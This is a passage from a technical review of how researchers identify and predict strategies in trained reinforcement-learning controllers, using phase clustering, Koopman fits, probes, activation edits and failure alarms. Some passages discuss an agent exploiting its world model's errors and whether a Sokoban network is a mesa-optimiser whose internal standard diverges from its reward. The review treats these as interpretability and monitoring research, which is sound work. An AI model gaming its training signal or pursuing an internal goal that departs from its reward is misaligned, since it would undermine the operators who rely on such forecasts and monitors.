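They also looked for familiar quantities in the recurrent state. Five to eight combinations of its 64 units account for 90% of its variation. A linear fit to this activity explains 91% of the variance in the average odour concentration over the last 0.3 seconds, and 59% of the variance in the average rate of odour encounters over about two seconds. Plots of the activity also clearly show heading and time since the last odour. During lost behaviour, the activity in four of the five networks goes round a loop every 17 to 28 steps, much like the insect itself, while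 the fifth has no clear loop. These results don't establish that a network uses these quantities to choose its actions. Testing that requires probes and interventions on the network itself.

The preprint reports another resemblance to insects. In four of the five networks, the internal state took longer to settle into its "lost" pattern after the agent left the plume than into its "tracking" pattern after the agent entered it. Flies take about twice as long to start casting after losing an odour as they do to start surging after finding one.

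### What the five best networks can establish

Singh and colleagues analysed only the best five of 14 trained networks, and they mention large differences in performance between networks. If all five share a trait, the proportion of the 14 with that trait could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. The best networks are also more likely to share whatever strategy works best on the tests, so selecting them probably makes centreline-following look more universal than it is.

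Keeping only the best five of the 14 networks does little harm to the study's question, which is how a network can solve the task well and whether insects might do the same. It would also suit an engineer who plans to train 14 networks and keep the best. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to predict what a single training run will produce or how controllers fail, because the nine discarded networks would have been the best source of failures. Even the five that were kept varied somewhat, with some spiralling and others slithering.

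### Dividing a stride into phases

Setting thresholds by eye works for a few modules but depends heavily on the observer's judgement. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, tried to find the boundaries automatically for HalfCheetah, a standard simulated runner with one front leg and one rear leg. Running suits this approach because it repeats. Martius and Olbrich point out that, in the extreme case, the phase of the stride alone determines every joint angle of a walking body.

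Yasui and colleagues recorded five runs of 1,000 steps from one trained controller. Each state consists of 17 numbers, such as body height, pitch and joint speeds. An algorithm called UMAP placed the states on a flat map so that similar states ended up close together, and a clustering algorithm then grouped neighbouring points. To choose the number of groups, from 2 to 20, the researchers minimised

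$$H = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of steps in group $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the next step is in group $j$. $H$ is zero when the current group always determines the next one. The minimum was at ten groups, which the researchers call phases.

Pictures of the runner show what it does in each phase. It starts in the air, lands on its front leg, pulls in its rear leg, leans back and takes off again. After take-off, it returns directly to the first phase in 51% of steps. In another 45%, it enters a detour of four more phases, in which it leans back further, lands on its rear leg or on both, and jumps again. Each of the other phases has one successor that follows it more than 70% of the time.

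To explain this fork, Yasui and colleagues approximated the controller within each phase with a simpler model, in which each torque is a sum of curves, one for each state variable. These models explained 61% to 90% of the variance in the torques. Pitching speed contributed much more to the torques before a detour than before a direct return. The researchers conclude that the controller switches between the two cycles according to pitching speed.

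Elsewhere, however, they describe the detour as the result of the runner failing to return to the first phase. Choosing between two strides and recovering from a poor take-off are different strategies, and the recordings fit both. To distinguish them, one could replay the torques of a normal take-off with the body initially pitching faster. If the runner still ended up on the detour, the cause would be its momentum and not the controller's response to it.

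The same team later found that the method gave no consistent phases for two other simulated bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026), they attribute this to two flaws. States that look alike can lead to different actions, and $H$ can be low simply because the body rarely changes group. For example, a body that alternates between 50 steps in one group and 50 in another has an $H$ of only 0.1. HalfCheetah's ten phases are much more informative but have a higher $H$, about 0.4.

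The revised method groups steps by state, action, next state and next action. It scores a grouping by

$$C = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_{ii})\,\max_{j\ne i} p_{ij}$$

which is highest when the body leaves each phase quickly and always for the same next phase. Averaged over ten seeds, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah, from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant and from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. Some of this improvement is built in, because the researchers also used $C$ to choose the number of groups.

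The score is also hard to compare between bodies. If each phase of a perfectly regular gait lasts seven steps, the chance of leaving a phase at any step is 1/7, and $C$ is only $(1/7)^2$, or about 0.02. Walker2D's low score may therefore mean only that its phases are long. HalfCheetah scores well because each of its phases lasts about one step, so they are little more than successive frames of its stride. For Walker2D, the pictures are more informative than the score. They show the walker dragging one leg like a rod while the other pulls in, kicks and lands.

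### Which conditions lead to which strategy?

Phases describe a movement but not the circumstances in which a controller adopts one strategy over another. To address this, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. They tested it in a game on an eight-by-eight grid, where an agent collects up to three fuel pods and reaches a goal while a pursuer chases it. The agent plans its moves with a learned world model.

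The researchers first listed milestones, such as reaching a pod or the goal. They then labelled each time step with a strategy according to the next milestone the agent reached, for example "going for the fuel closest to the goal". The tree learned to predict this label from 132 features, mainly positions, distances and comparisons between distances. One of its rules is that the agent heads straight for the goal if it is closer to the goal than to the pod nearest the goal.

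The tree classified the strategy correctly 78% of the time, but the figure falls to 44% when every strategy counts equally. The tree therefore does well on the common strategies but misses many of the rare ones, which may be the ones a safety engineer most wants to know about. A tree trained only on runs simulated by the world model did nearly as well on real runs, with 76% and 38%, though it applied its tests in a different order.

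The labels also assume that the agent was aiming for whatever it reached next. An agent that happened to cross a pod on its way to the goal would be labelled as having gone for the pod. The method is also limited to strategies that are already on the list. It would not have identified box surfing in hide-and-seek unless a researcher had thought of riding a box as a milestone.

### Fitting a linear model to the trajectories

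Redman takes an approach that needs no list of strategies and no thresholds. It relies on Koopman theory, according to which a nonlinear system can behave linearly if we describe it with more quantities. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2016), in *Generalizing Koopman Theory to allow for inputs and control*, extended the theory to systems with a control input. One of their examples amounts to

$$\dot{x}_1 = \mu x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \lambda\,(x_2 - x_1^2) + \delta u$$

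where $u$ is the input. The square makes this nonlinear. But if we treat $x_1^2$ as a third quantity, $y_3$, its rate of change is $2\mu y_3$, and all three equations are linear. For most machines no short list of quantities works exactly, so researchers settle for an approximation.

Redman's procedure has five steps:

1. Pause training, run the controller for 100 trials, and record all states and actions.
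2. Join each state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector, $z_t$. These time delays serve as the extra quantities.
3. Write each action as a vector, $u_t$, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others.
4. Find the matrices $A$ and $B$ that best fit $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t$.
5. Calculate the size of the largest eigenvalue of $A$, and the rank of the matrix $[B, AB, A^2B, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ as a fraction of its maximum, $n$.

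An eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern of movement grows or shrinks at each step when no action is applied. Even a small difference from 1 has a large effect over a whole run. With an eigenvalue of 0.98, a disturbance halves in about 34 steps, and less than 2% of it remains after 200. With an eigenvalue of 1.02, it doubles every 35 steps and grows more than fiftyfold in 200. A real joint angle cannot keep growing, so an eigenvalue above 1 can describe only part of a movement.

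The rank counts the independent directions in which the actions can push $z$ within $n$ steps. If the fraction is 1, the actions can in principle steer the linear model to any state, which engineers call controllability. Controllability does not account for how much force or precision the steering would need.

Redman applied the procedure to three standard tasks. Each task had 25 controllers trained with PPO and 25 trained with A2C, a related algorithm without PPO's restraint on large policy updates.

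In CartPole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. PPO soon earned more reward than A2C, and its largest eigenvalue was closer to 1, which Redman interprets as greater stability. The rank rose with training under both algorithms. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land between two flags, PPO again earned more reward. Its largest eigenvalue was smaller than A2C's, and its rank was higher.

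On the acrobot, by contrast, A2C improved quickly, reaching a return of about −300 within 2,000 epochs (rounds of training), and its largest eigenvalue dropped at the same time. PPO improved more slowly but ended with a higher return, a bigger drop in the eigenvalue and a bigger rise in the rank. Redman interprets the drop in the eigenvalue as a loss of stability, because the controller has to launch the tip over the line instead of holding it steady.

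So Redman interprets a falling eigenvalue as more stability in two tasks and less in the third. In the usual mathematical sense of stability, a smaller eigenvalue always means that disturbances die out faster. Redman's interpretations are reasonable for tasks we already understand, but someone who saw the eigenvalue fall in an unfamiliar task would not know what to infer about the strategy.

Run length may also have an effect. Better controllers produce shorter recordings in acrobot, because they finish the task early, and longer ones in CartPole, because they keep the run going. Comparing segments of equal length would test whether this matters.

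Neither number shows that the acrobot pumps. The same fit might show it, because the angle of a complex eigenvalue gives the frequency of an oscillation, but Redman reports only the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue.

### A change before the reward rises

The reward for A2C controllers on CartPole stayed fairly flat for the first 1,000 epochs. But towards the end of that period, the largest eigenvalue was falling and the rank was rising, as they had in the more successful PPO controllers. Redman guessed that the A2C controllers were improving in a way that did not yet show in the reward, and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to climb soon afterwards and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

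Researchers use the term "hidden progress measure" for a quantity that changes in this way before the reward does. Such a measure could help someone decide whether to continue a training run whose reward is flat. It could also show that a controller's strategy is changing while its reward is not, as when the hide-and-seek teams changed tactics without either side gaining reward.

Redman's prediction came before the extra training, which counts in its favour. But the evidence comes from one task and one algorithm, with measurements only every 200 epochs and curves averaged over 25 controllers. We don't know whether the controllers whose eigenvalues fell first were also the ones whose reward rose first, or how often the measures change without a later improvement. A simpler statistic, such as how far the pole usually leans, might have supported the same prediction.

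### Can the machine be separated from its controller?

In Redman's model, $A$ is supposed to describe how the machine moves by itself and $B$ how actions change that movement. Recordings of a trained controller may not contain enough information to separate them, because the controller chooses its actions according to the state. Suppose that $u_t = Kz_t$ for some matrix $K$. Then for any matrix $M$ of the right shape,

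$$(A - MK)\,z_t + (B + M)\,u_t = Az_t + Bu_t$$

so infinitely many pairs of matrices fit the recordings equally well.

In an example from Proctor and colleagues, a quantity follows $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$, and the controller always sets $u_t = -x_t$, so the recorded $x$ halves at every step. The true coefficients, $A = 1.5$ on $x_t$ and $B = 1$ on $u_t$, fit the recordings perfectly, but so do $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$. The first pair describes an unstable machine that needs constant correction, and the second describes a stable machine whose motor has no effect. Redman accepts a fit only if its error is low, but this check can't distinguish the two pairs because both have zero error.

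The usual remedy is to disturb the actions slightly so that they no longer depend only on the state. Proctor and colleagues recovered the true values this way. The disturbance has to reach the machine, because noise added only to the recorded data would push the fit towards the wrong values. *Learning Control-Relevant Koopman Representations from Input-Output Trajectories* (2026) uses 60 recordings for each fit, 40 with random inputs and 20 with a feedback controller plus extra random variation. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) instead uses the controller's known equations to work out the machine's own behaviour. That method assumes a linear controller, so it would not apply directly to a neural network.

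Redman's controllers choose among two to four discrete actions, usually partly at random, rather than following a linear rule. The discrete choices and the randomness both help the fit separate $A$ from $B$. But the randomness normally shrinks during training, so $A$ and $B$ may become harder to separate as the controller improves. This could account for some of the trends during training.

CartPole allows a rough check because its physics is known. With Gymnasium's constants, the tilt of an unpushed pole near upright grows by about 8% per step. The run ends once the pole leans more than 12 degrees, so the pole is always near upright. If $A$ described only the cart and pole, its largest eigenvalue should therefore be about 1.08 at every stage of training. In Redman's results it moves towards 1 as the controllers improve, which suggests that $A$ includes some of the controller's corrections.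 Redman's fit also discards the weakest components of the data, which might hide the effect of the falling pole. The rank should also stay constant during training, since the real cart and pole are fully controllable from the start.

A strategy is a property of the machine and controller together, and the two numbers can still be useful for describing that combination. A hidden progress measure doesn't need a physical meaning, as long as it predicts progress. But a change in these numbers is not good evidence that a controller has made its machine more stable or more controllable. Rerunning the trained controllers with a few random actions mixed in would be an easy way to find out how much this problem affects the estimates.

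### Different strategies, almost the same path

All of these methods assume that different strategies leave different traces in the recordings. Tovey, Lohrmann and Holm (2024), in *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the traces barely differ. They trained simulated swimmers the size of bacteria to find the source of a chemical. At each decision, a swimmer senses only how much the concentration has changed since the last one. It can swim forwards, rotate clockwise, rotate anticlockwise or do nothing. It is rewarded when the concentration rises and is not penalised when it falls. Collisions with water molecules also push and turn the swimmer at random (Brownian motion).

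The researchers varied the swimmers' shape, size and speed, with 20 training runs for each combination of size and speed. They found it "almost impossible" to identify strategies from the paths alone because successful swimmers took such similar ones. So they fed each trained network a range of made-up concentration changes, from −10 to 10, recorded the probability of each action, and grouped the networks by those probabilities.

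In about 83% of cases, the network swims when the concentration is rising and rotates in a fixed direction when it is falling, which is close to the "run and tumble" of real bacteria. In about 13%, it swims almost all the time and rotates only when the concentration is barely changing. In the remaining 4%, mostly small swimmers, it swims when the concentration is rising and otherwise does nothing until the water turns the swimmer round.

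These shares are approximate, because the clustering forced every network into one of the main groups. Tovey and colleagues also looked through the answers by hand and found rarer strategies, including one in which small swimmers moved only when the concentration was falling. They put the rare strategies at 5.9% of the total, but that figure comes from the variance in the networks' answers, which is not the same as the proportion of networks.

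The small swimmers follow similar paths because random turning is stronger than their own turning, so a swimmer that rotates and one that waits both end up facing a new direction after a while. In calmer water, the one that rotates would still find the source, but the one that waits could get stuck facing the wrong way. Recordings of position alone from the training conditions would not reveal this difference.

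Tovey and colleagues say that only the neural networks reveal how the swimmers decide. But they examined the networks' outputs, not their internal activity, so they were still testing behaviour. The test worked because they chose the inputs themselves instead of waiting for them to occur. Logging the swimmers' actions as well as their positions would probably have revealed much of the difference too.

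Choosing the inputs was easy because each swimmer receives a single number and has no memory. HalfCheetah's controller receives 17 numbers, and trying ten values of each in every combination would take $10^{17}$ queries. For a recurrent network like the plume tracker, the output also depends on everything the network has received since the start of the run.

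## What does the inside of the network reveal about what it will do next?

Anyone who has a controller's trained network can read its internal state, which recordings of the machine do not contain. In a box-pushing puzzle, researchers have found networks whose internal state contains each box's route several moves before the first push, but there is less evidence from robots.

### Reading a network and changing it

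A neural network computes each action through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from them, while the network itself stays fixed. The usual kind is linear. It takes a vector of activations $g$, gives each possible answer $k$ the score

$$\ell_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. The weights $w_k$ come from examples where the researcher already knows the right answer.

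An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a wall clock is in view of a drone's camera. A probe might well read the time from the drone's activations, because the image passes through them, even if no motor command ever depends on the time. Similarly, the plume tracker's internal state contains a running average of the odour, but the tracker may not use it.

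To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations while it runs and see whether its actions change. A simple way is to add the probe's own weights:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding $w_k$ to the activations raises the probe's score for answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, so the probe's reading will always shift towards $k$. The network's behaviour will shift towards $k$ only if the rest of the network uses the same direction. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, so the test should also compare the effect with that of adding random vectors of about the same size.

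### A plan in a box-pushing puzzle

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both methods to an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

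The agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a simulator, learned or otherwise, for trying out moves. Each of its three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. All three layers run three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels. It also solves more of the difficult levels if researchers hold it still for a few steps at the start, which suggests that it does something useful with the extra computation.

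Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track two things about each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which side. The second is whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction. Each question has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The correct answers come from watching the rest of the game.

The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for a single square, so each had 160 weights. They did far better than similar probes trained on the picture of the board, which means that the network had already computed most of what the probes needed. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stores its information about a square at the matching place in its layers.

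The team also tested whether the agent stores an ordered list of its next moves. Even with access to a whole layer at once, probes for "the action in $n$ steps", with $n$ from 1 to 10, were only slightly better than probes given just the board. The plan therefore includes where each box will go, but usually not which box the agent will move first.

The arrows change from tick to tick. In levels the researchers built by hand, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from the area it needed to reach. Over the next few ticks, a longer path replaced that one. On average over 1,000 games, the arrows matched the agent's later moves increasingly well as the researchers held it still for five steps (15 extra ticks). This average is stronger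 evidence of planning than the individual examples, which the researchers designed to be easy to see.

### What happened when researchers edited the plan

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction vector to one square to start the agent or the box on the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way:

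| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, though their success varied greatly between vectors. They probably did well because each level had only two sensible routes, so anything that disrupted the short one left the long one. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked and the probe's vectors usually did.

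Other edits improved the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels without extra thinking time and most of them with it. Adding the vector for "the agent will step into the corridor" let it solve such levels without the extra time. A random disturbance is unlikely to improve play in this way, so this result is better evidence that the arrows work as a plan than the detour result is.

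Bush and colleagues tested the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The probes for the arrows improved mostly near the start of that period, when the agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time. We would expect this if the arrows were the plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation proves little by itself. It also doesn't show that the arrows are a hidden progress measure, because they developed alongside the ability and not clearly before it.

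### The circuit behind the plan

Probes can locate the plan without showing how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC agent, trained for two billion steps. They examined each of its 96 channels (a channel holds one number per square) and found that they didn't need a probe. In 59 channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Of the other 37, some hold the next action or the positions of objects, and the team couldn't interpret 21.

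By reading the weights between channels, they found roughly this procedure:

1. Filters on the input mark possible first moves beside the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Recurrent weights extend each path, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path straight ahead more strongly than round a corner.
3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path that has hit a dead end and erase it.
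4. Where two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left.

The team tested parts of this by intervening in the network. When they forced a positive value at a dead end, the agent's plan continued through the wall. When they deleted the weights between two competing directions, both paths stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether their channels or probes were better for controlling the agent. Editing the box channels made the agent take a different action of their choosing 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the channels that hold the agent's own path, the rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The researchers say that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Using these channels makes a probe more accurate, but editing them has no effect, so a probe that predicts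 well may still control the agent poorly.

Knowing this agent's mechanism allows a prediction that knowing its reward does not. The path channels do not record how long a route is. The agent usually takes short routes because they join up first, and the first complete route suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who knew only the reward would have expected it to take the shorter one, because it lost 0.1 points per step.

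They go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a learned system that itself searches for actions that score well by some internal standard. On this view, the path channels serve as that standard, which differs slightly from the reward because it ignores length. "Mesa-optimiser" is a fair description of the search, but the internal standard covers little more than connecting boxes to targets. This is far from showing that the network has a goal it would pursue by other means outside Sokoban.

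The detailed analysis covers one network. A simpler automatic method found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting weights, so the circuit is less likely to be a fluke of one training run.

This kind of work takes skilled people a long time, though AI may be changing that. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it formed plans. Without web access, the team rediscovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings (75.8%) from Bush and colleagues. It did best on probing and worse on interventions, and it missed the finding that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. The underlying models may have been trained on the original paper, but other research systems built on some of the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings,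 so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

### Predicting the next five moves

The studies of Sokoban plans ask whether a plan exists. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked how much an observer gains by seeing it. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. In one condition the predictor saw just the board and the current action, and in another it also saw part of the agent's internal computation:

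| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor also saw | Gain in action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches through simulated futures in a learned world model | The sequence of moves its search visited most | From 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use a world model | All its simulated sequences | Similar to MuZero |
| DRC | Recurrent network without a world model | Its internal state at every tick | Moderate |
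| IMPALA | Feedforward network that shows no sign of planning | Its last convolutional layer | Moderate |

(The figures for MuZero are for 50,000 training examples. IMPALA is also the name of the algorithm that trained the DRC agents.)

IMPALA's internal layer could improve predictions only by putting information about the board in a form that was easier to learn from, not by revealing a hidden plan. The agent had no memory, so everything inside it was a function of the board, which the predictor could already see. Sokoban is also deterministic, and the agents always took their most probable action, so the board fully determined what IMPALA did for the rest of the game. Chung and colleagues mention the easier form as one of two possible explanations for the gains with both IMPALA and DRC. Either could be true for DRC, which does have memory.

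The moderate gain for DRC is surprising given the detailed plans that Bush and colleagues found in the same kind of agent. This may be partly because DRC stores routes but not the order of moves, and a correct forecast needs five actions in the right order. The DRC agent in the prediction study also received a tenth as much training as theirs. In addition, its predictor had to be trained to locate the plan within the network, while the probes were applied to one square at a time. Giving the predictor the decoded arrows would be an easy way to test whether locating the plan was the difficulty.

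Chung and colleagues also tried to predict an event: whether the agent would stand on a particular empty square within five steps. They chose the square at random and painted it blue, which did not affect the game. MuZero's and Thinker's plans improved the predictions a lot, but the internal states of DRC and IMPALA did not help. The researchers suggest that these two agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect their reward. This explanation is not quite convincing for DRC, because the predictor received the board with the blue square marked, and DRC's memory should contain arrows for the squares the agent is going to enter. The predictor may simply have failed to match the two, since it compressed the board and each tick's internal state into separate summaries of 128 numbers.

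### Running the controller in a simulator

Running a copy of a controller in a simulator is a way to predict what it will do without understanding how it works. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside the DRC and IMPALA agents, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This predicted both actions and events better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker did, because the world model was almost perfect.

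They then made the world model worse by shrinking it, by replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing (which the model could not represent), or by displaying the player up to one square from its true position. Action forecasts from a simulated copy generally lost more accuracy than those from a plan. Chung and colleagues think that a copy placed in a faulty simulation meets boards unlike any it trained on and behaves strangely, while a plan can be roughly right even if the predicted boards are not. For the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

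The difference in this comparison could come from the agents rather than the method of prediction, because the plans came from MuZero and Thinker while the simulated copies came from DRC and IMPALA. These harder settings also had only one trained agent of each kind.

Simulation also requires a world model that can generate the controller's usual input, which is hard when that input is video from a moving car. If the controller was trained in the same world model, it may have learned to exploit the model's errors, as the Doom player did, and a forecast made with that model would repeat those errors.

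### From five steps to twenty

Five steps is a short horizon. If each step's forecast is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then a five-step accuracy of $A$ implies

$$p = A^{1/5}, \qquad A_{20} = p^{20} = A^4$$

For MuZero without its plan, $p = 0.40^{1/5}$, or about 83%. With the plan, $p$ is about 97%. Over 20 steps, the chance of predicting every action correctly would be about 2.6% without the plan and 57% with it. That chance falls to 50% after about four steps without the plan and about 25 with it. Over 100 steps, it would be about 6% with the plan.

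The errors are surely not independent, but it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the result. If they cluster in a few confusing levels, long forecasts will be more accurate than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where 87% of positions are perfectly predictable and the rest are unpredictable, accuracy would still be 87% after 20 steps. But later moves are probably harder to predict than earlier ones, and a plan that covers only ten moves doesn't help predict the eleventh.

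Requiring a forecast to get every action right is also a very strict test. An agent that pushes the left box before the right one has much the same strategy as an agent that pushes the right one first, but a forecast that got the order wrong would score zero. Forecasting whether the agent will block a corridor requires much less detail, and the forecast may stay accurate for much longer.

### Is the plan binding?

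MuZero runs a new search before every move, and Chung and colleagues point out that the new search may depart from the current plan. The 87% shows that a predictor can usually work out the next five moves from that plan, so the new searches must mostly agree with the old ones.

If a sequence of moves is the best one available, then after the first move, the remaining moves are still the best from there. A perfect planner in a predictable world would therefore keep the same plan, except where two plans were equally good. Real planners change course because a later search looks further ahead, two options are nearly tied, or something unexpected happens.

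DRC works differently because its plan stays in memory between moves. Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the remembered values of the path channels at each step and let the network rebuild what it could from the current board. This cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. When they wiped only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the number of other channels, the cut was still 41.3%. So the agent depends on the plan it made earlier, but it can still change that plan. When Bush and colleagues added or removed walls during a game, the arrows moved to new routes.

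A plan read from either agent is a forecast of what it will do if nothing surprising happens. This limits the plan's usefulness for safety, because an operator most needs a forecast just after a surprise. Rereading the plan at every step and raising an alarm when it changes sharply would help, but would give less warning than a plan the agent was bound to follow.

### How much carries over to continuous control?

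Sokoban is a nearly ideal game for finding plans inside a network. Mistakes are permanent, so looking ahead helps. The network is built as a grid that matches the board, so the researchers knew where to look. A walking robot's network has no such map. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different network design and, in preliminary tests, in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

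Many controllers for continuous tasks may have nothing that counts as a plan. The chemical-seeking swimmers, for instance, have no memory, so, like IMPALA, they can't carry a decision from one step to the next. Their internals can still help explain why an observation leads to an action, but contain no extra information about the future.

Errors also build up differently. A forecast of joint angles is never exactly right, so what matters is how far off it is. Suppose each step adds a fresh error of up to $\epsilon$, and the motion multiplies the existing error by a factor $\lambda$:

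$$\delta_{k+1} = \lambda\,\delta_k + \epsilon$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the total never exceeds $10\epsilon$, however far ahead the forecast goes. If $\lambda$ is 1.1, it reaches about $57\epsilon$ after 20 steps and keeps growing. A robot with a steady gait that recovers from small pushes could therefore be easier to predict over hundreds of steps than a Sokoban agent over 20, even without access to a plan.

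In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to $\lambda$ in recurrent controllers. Their agents played games such as Jumper or searched for a goal in a ten-by-ten maze, seeing only the nine squares around them. An agent that reached the goal restarted the same maze with its memory intact. After a few rounds it settled on a route, and its internal state then traced the same closed loop every round. This happened with three types of recurrent network and with both PPO and an evolutionary training method.

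To see whether the loops were stable, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations from almost identical starting points and tracked the gap $\delta$ between them for 1,000 steps. Apart from a trivial difference in scaling, their measure is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}$$

It was mostly negative for trained agents, so small disturbances died away, and positive for untrained ones. Such loops are called limit cycles.

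The loops are not very surprising. The maze and the starting point stay the same, so an agent that repeats its route also repeats its observations, and a network in which the effects of disturbances fade will then repeat its internal states. Li and colleagues give much the same explanation. A loop adds little to prediction, because once the agent has settled into a route, anyone can forecast the next round from the last one.

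In a more useful experiment, they took the part of the settled internal state that correlated best with the agent's route, put it into an agent that had not yet explored the maze, and randomised the rest of the state. The agent typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised only that part, the advantage disappeared. That part therefore contains the route and controls it, even before the agent has travelled it.

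All of these tasks have discrete moves and repeat from a fixed start, and Li and colleagues say they have not tested continuous control or tasks without such repetition. The plume tracker's internal state also went round a loop when the tracker had lost the odour, which suggests that similar cycles occur in continuous control, but nobody has done the same experiment on it.

### Steering robots through internal features

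Most interventions on robot controllers have used vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models learn mainly by copying human demonstrations, so their behaviour is mostly not emergent in the sense used above. Experiments on them still provide the best evidence on whether researchers can read and change decisions inside a network that moves a real arm.

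Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons associated with words. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the network's running computation, which the researchers translated into the words it makes more likely. They picked groups of neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a high value. In simulation, the fast groups produced movements about 28% larger on average than the slow groups.

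On a real arm, the "low" neurons lowered the path of a toy penguin and the "slow" neurons reduced the speed of the commands. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal path as high and fast. The speed test was weaker than the height test because the arm carried out the normal commands while the researchers only recorded the altered network's commands.

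Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, got much more precise control. A single neuron often mixes several meanings, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Nearly all the $\alpha_i$ are zero at any moment. The team named a direction, for example "gripper closing next", only if the named fact was true almost every time the direction was active. They checked the names on new runs. They then held one direction at a high value while a simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion, the share of steps in which the arm moved the named way rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect.

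The names also help to explain failures. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not, the second explanation is more likely. On one model, an alarm based on the named directions ranked a failing case above a successful one 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for an alarm that used all the activations, and it raised half as many false alarms. But "next" is a very short horizon, and the study does not include a forecast of whole sequences like the one for MuZero.

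The difference between predicting and controlling shows up again in work by Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*. They trained linear classifiers to tell from a robot model's activations whether an attempt was failing, and these did well, with an average score of 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They then pushed the activations along the classifier's weight vector $v$:

$$r' = r + s\,\alpha\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v, \qquad s = \pm 1$$

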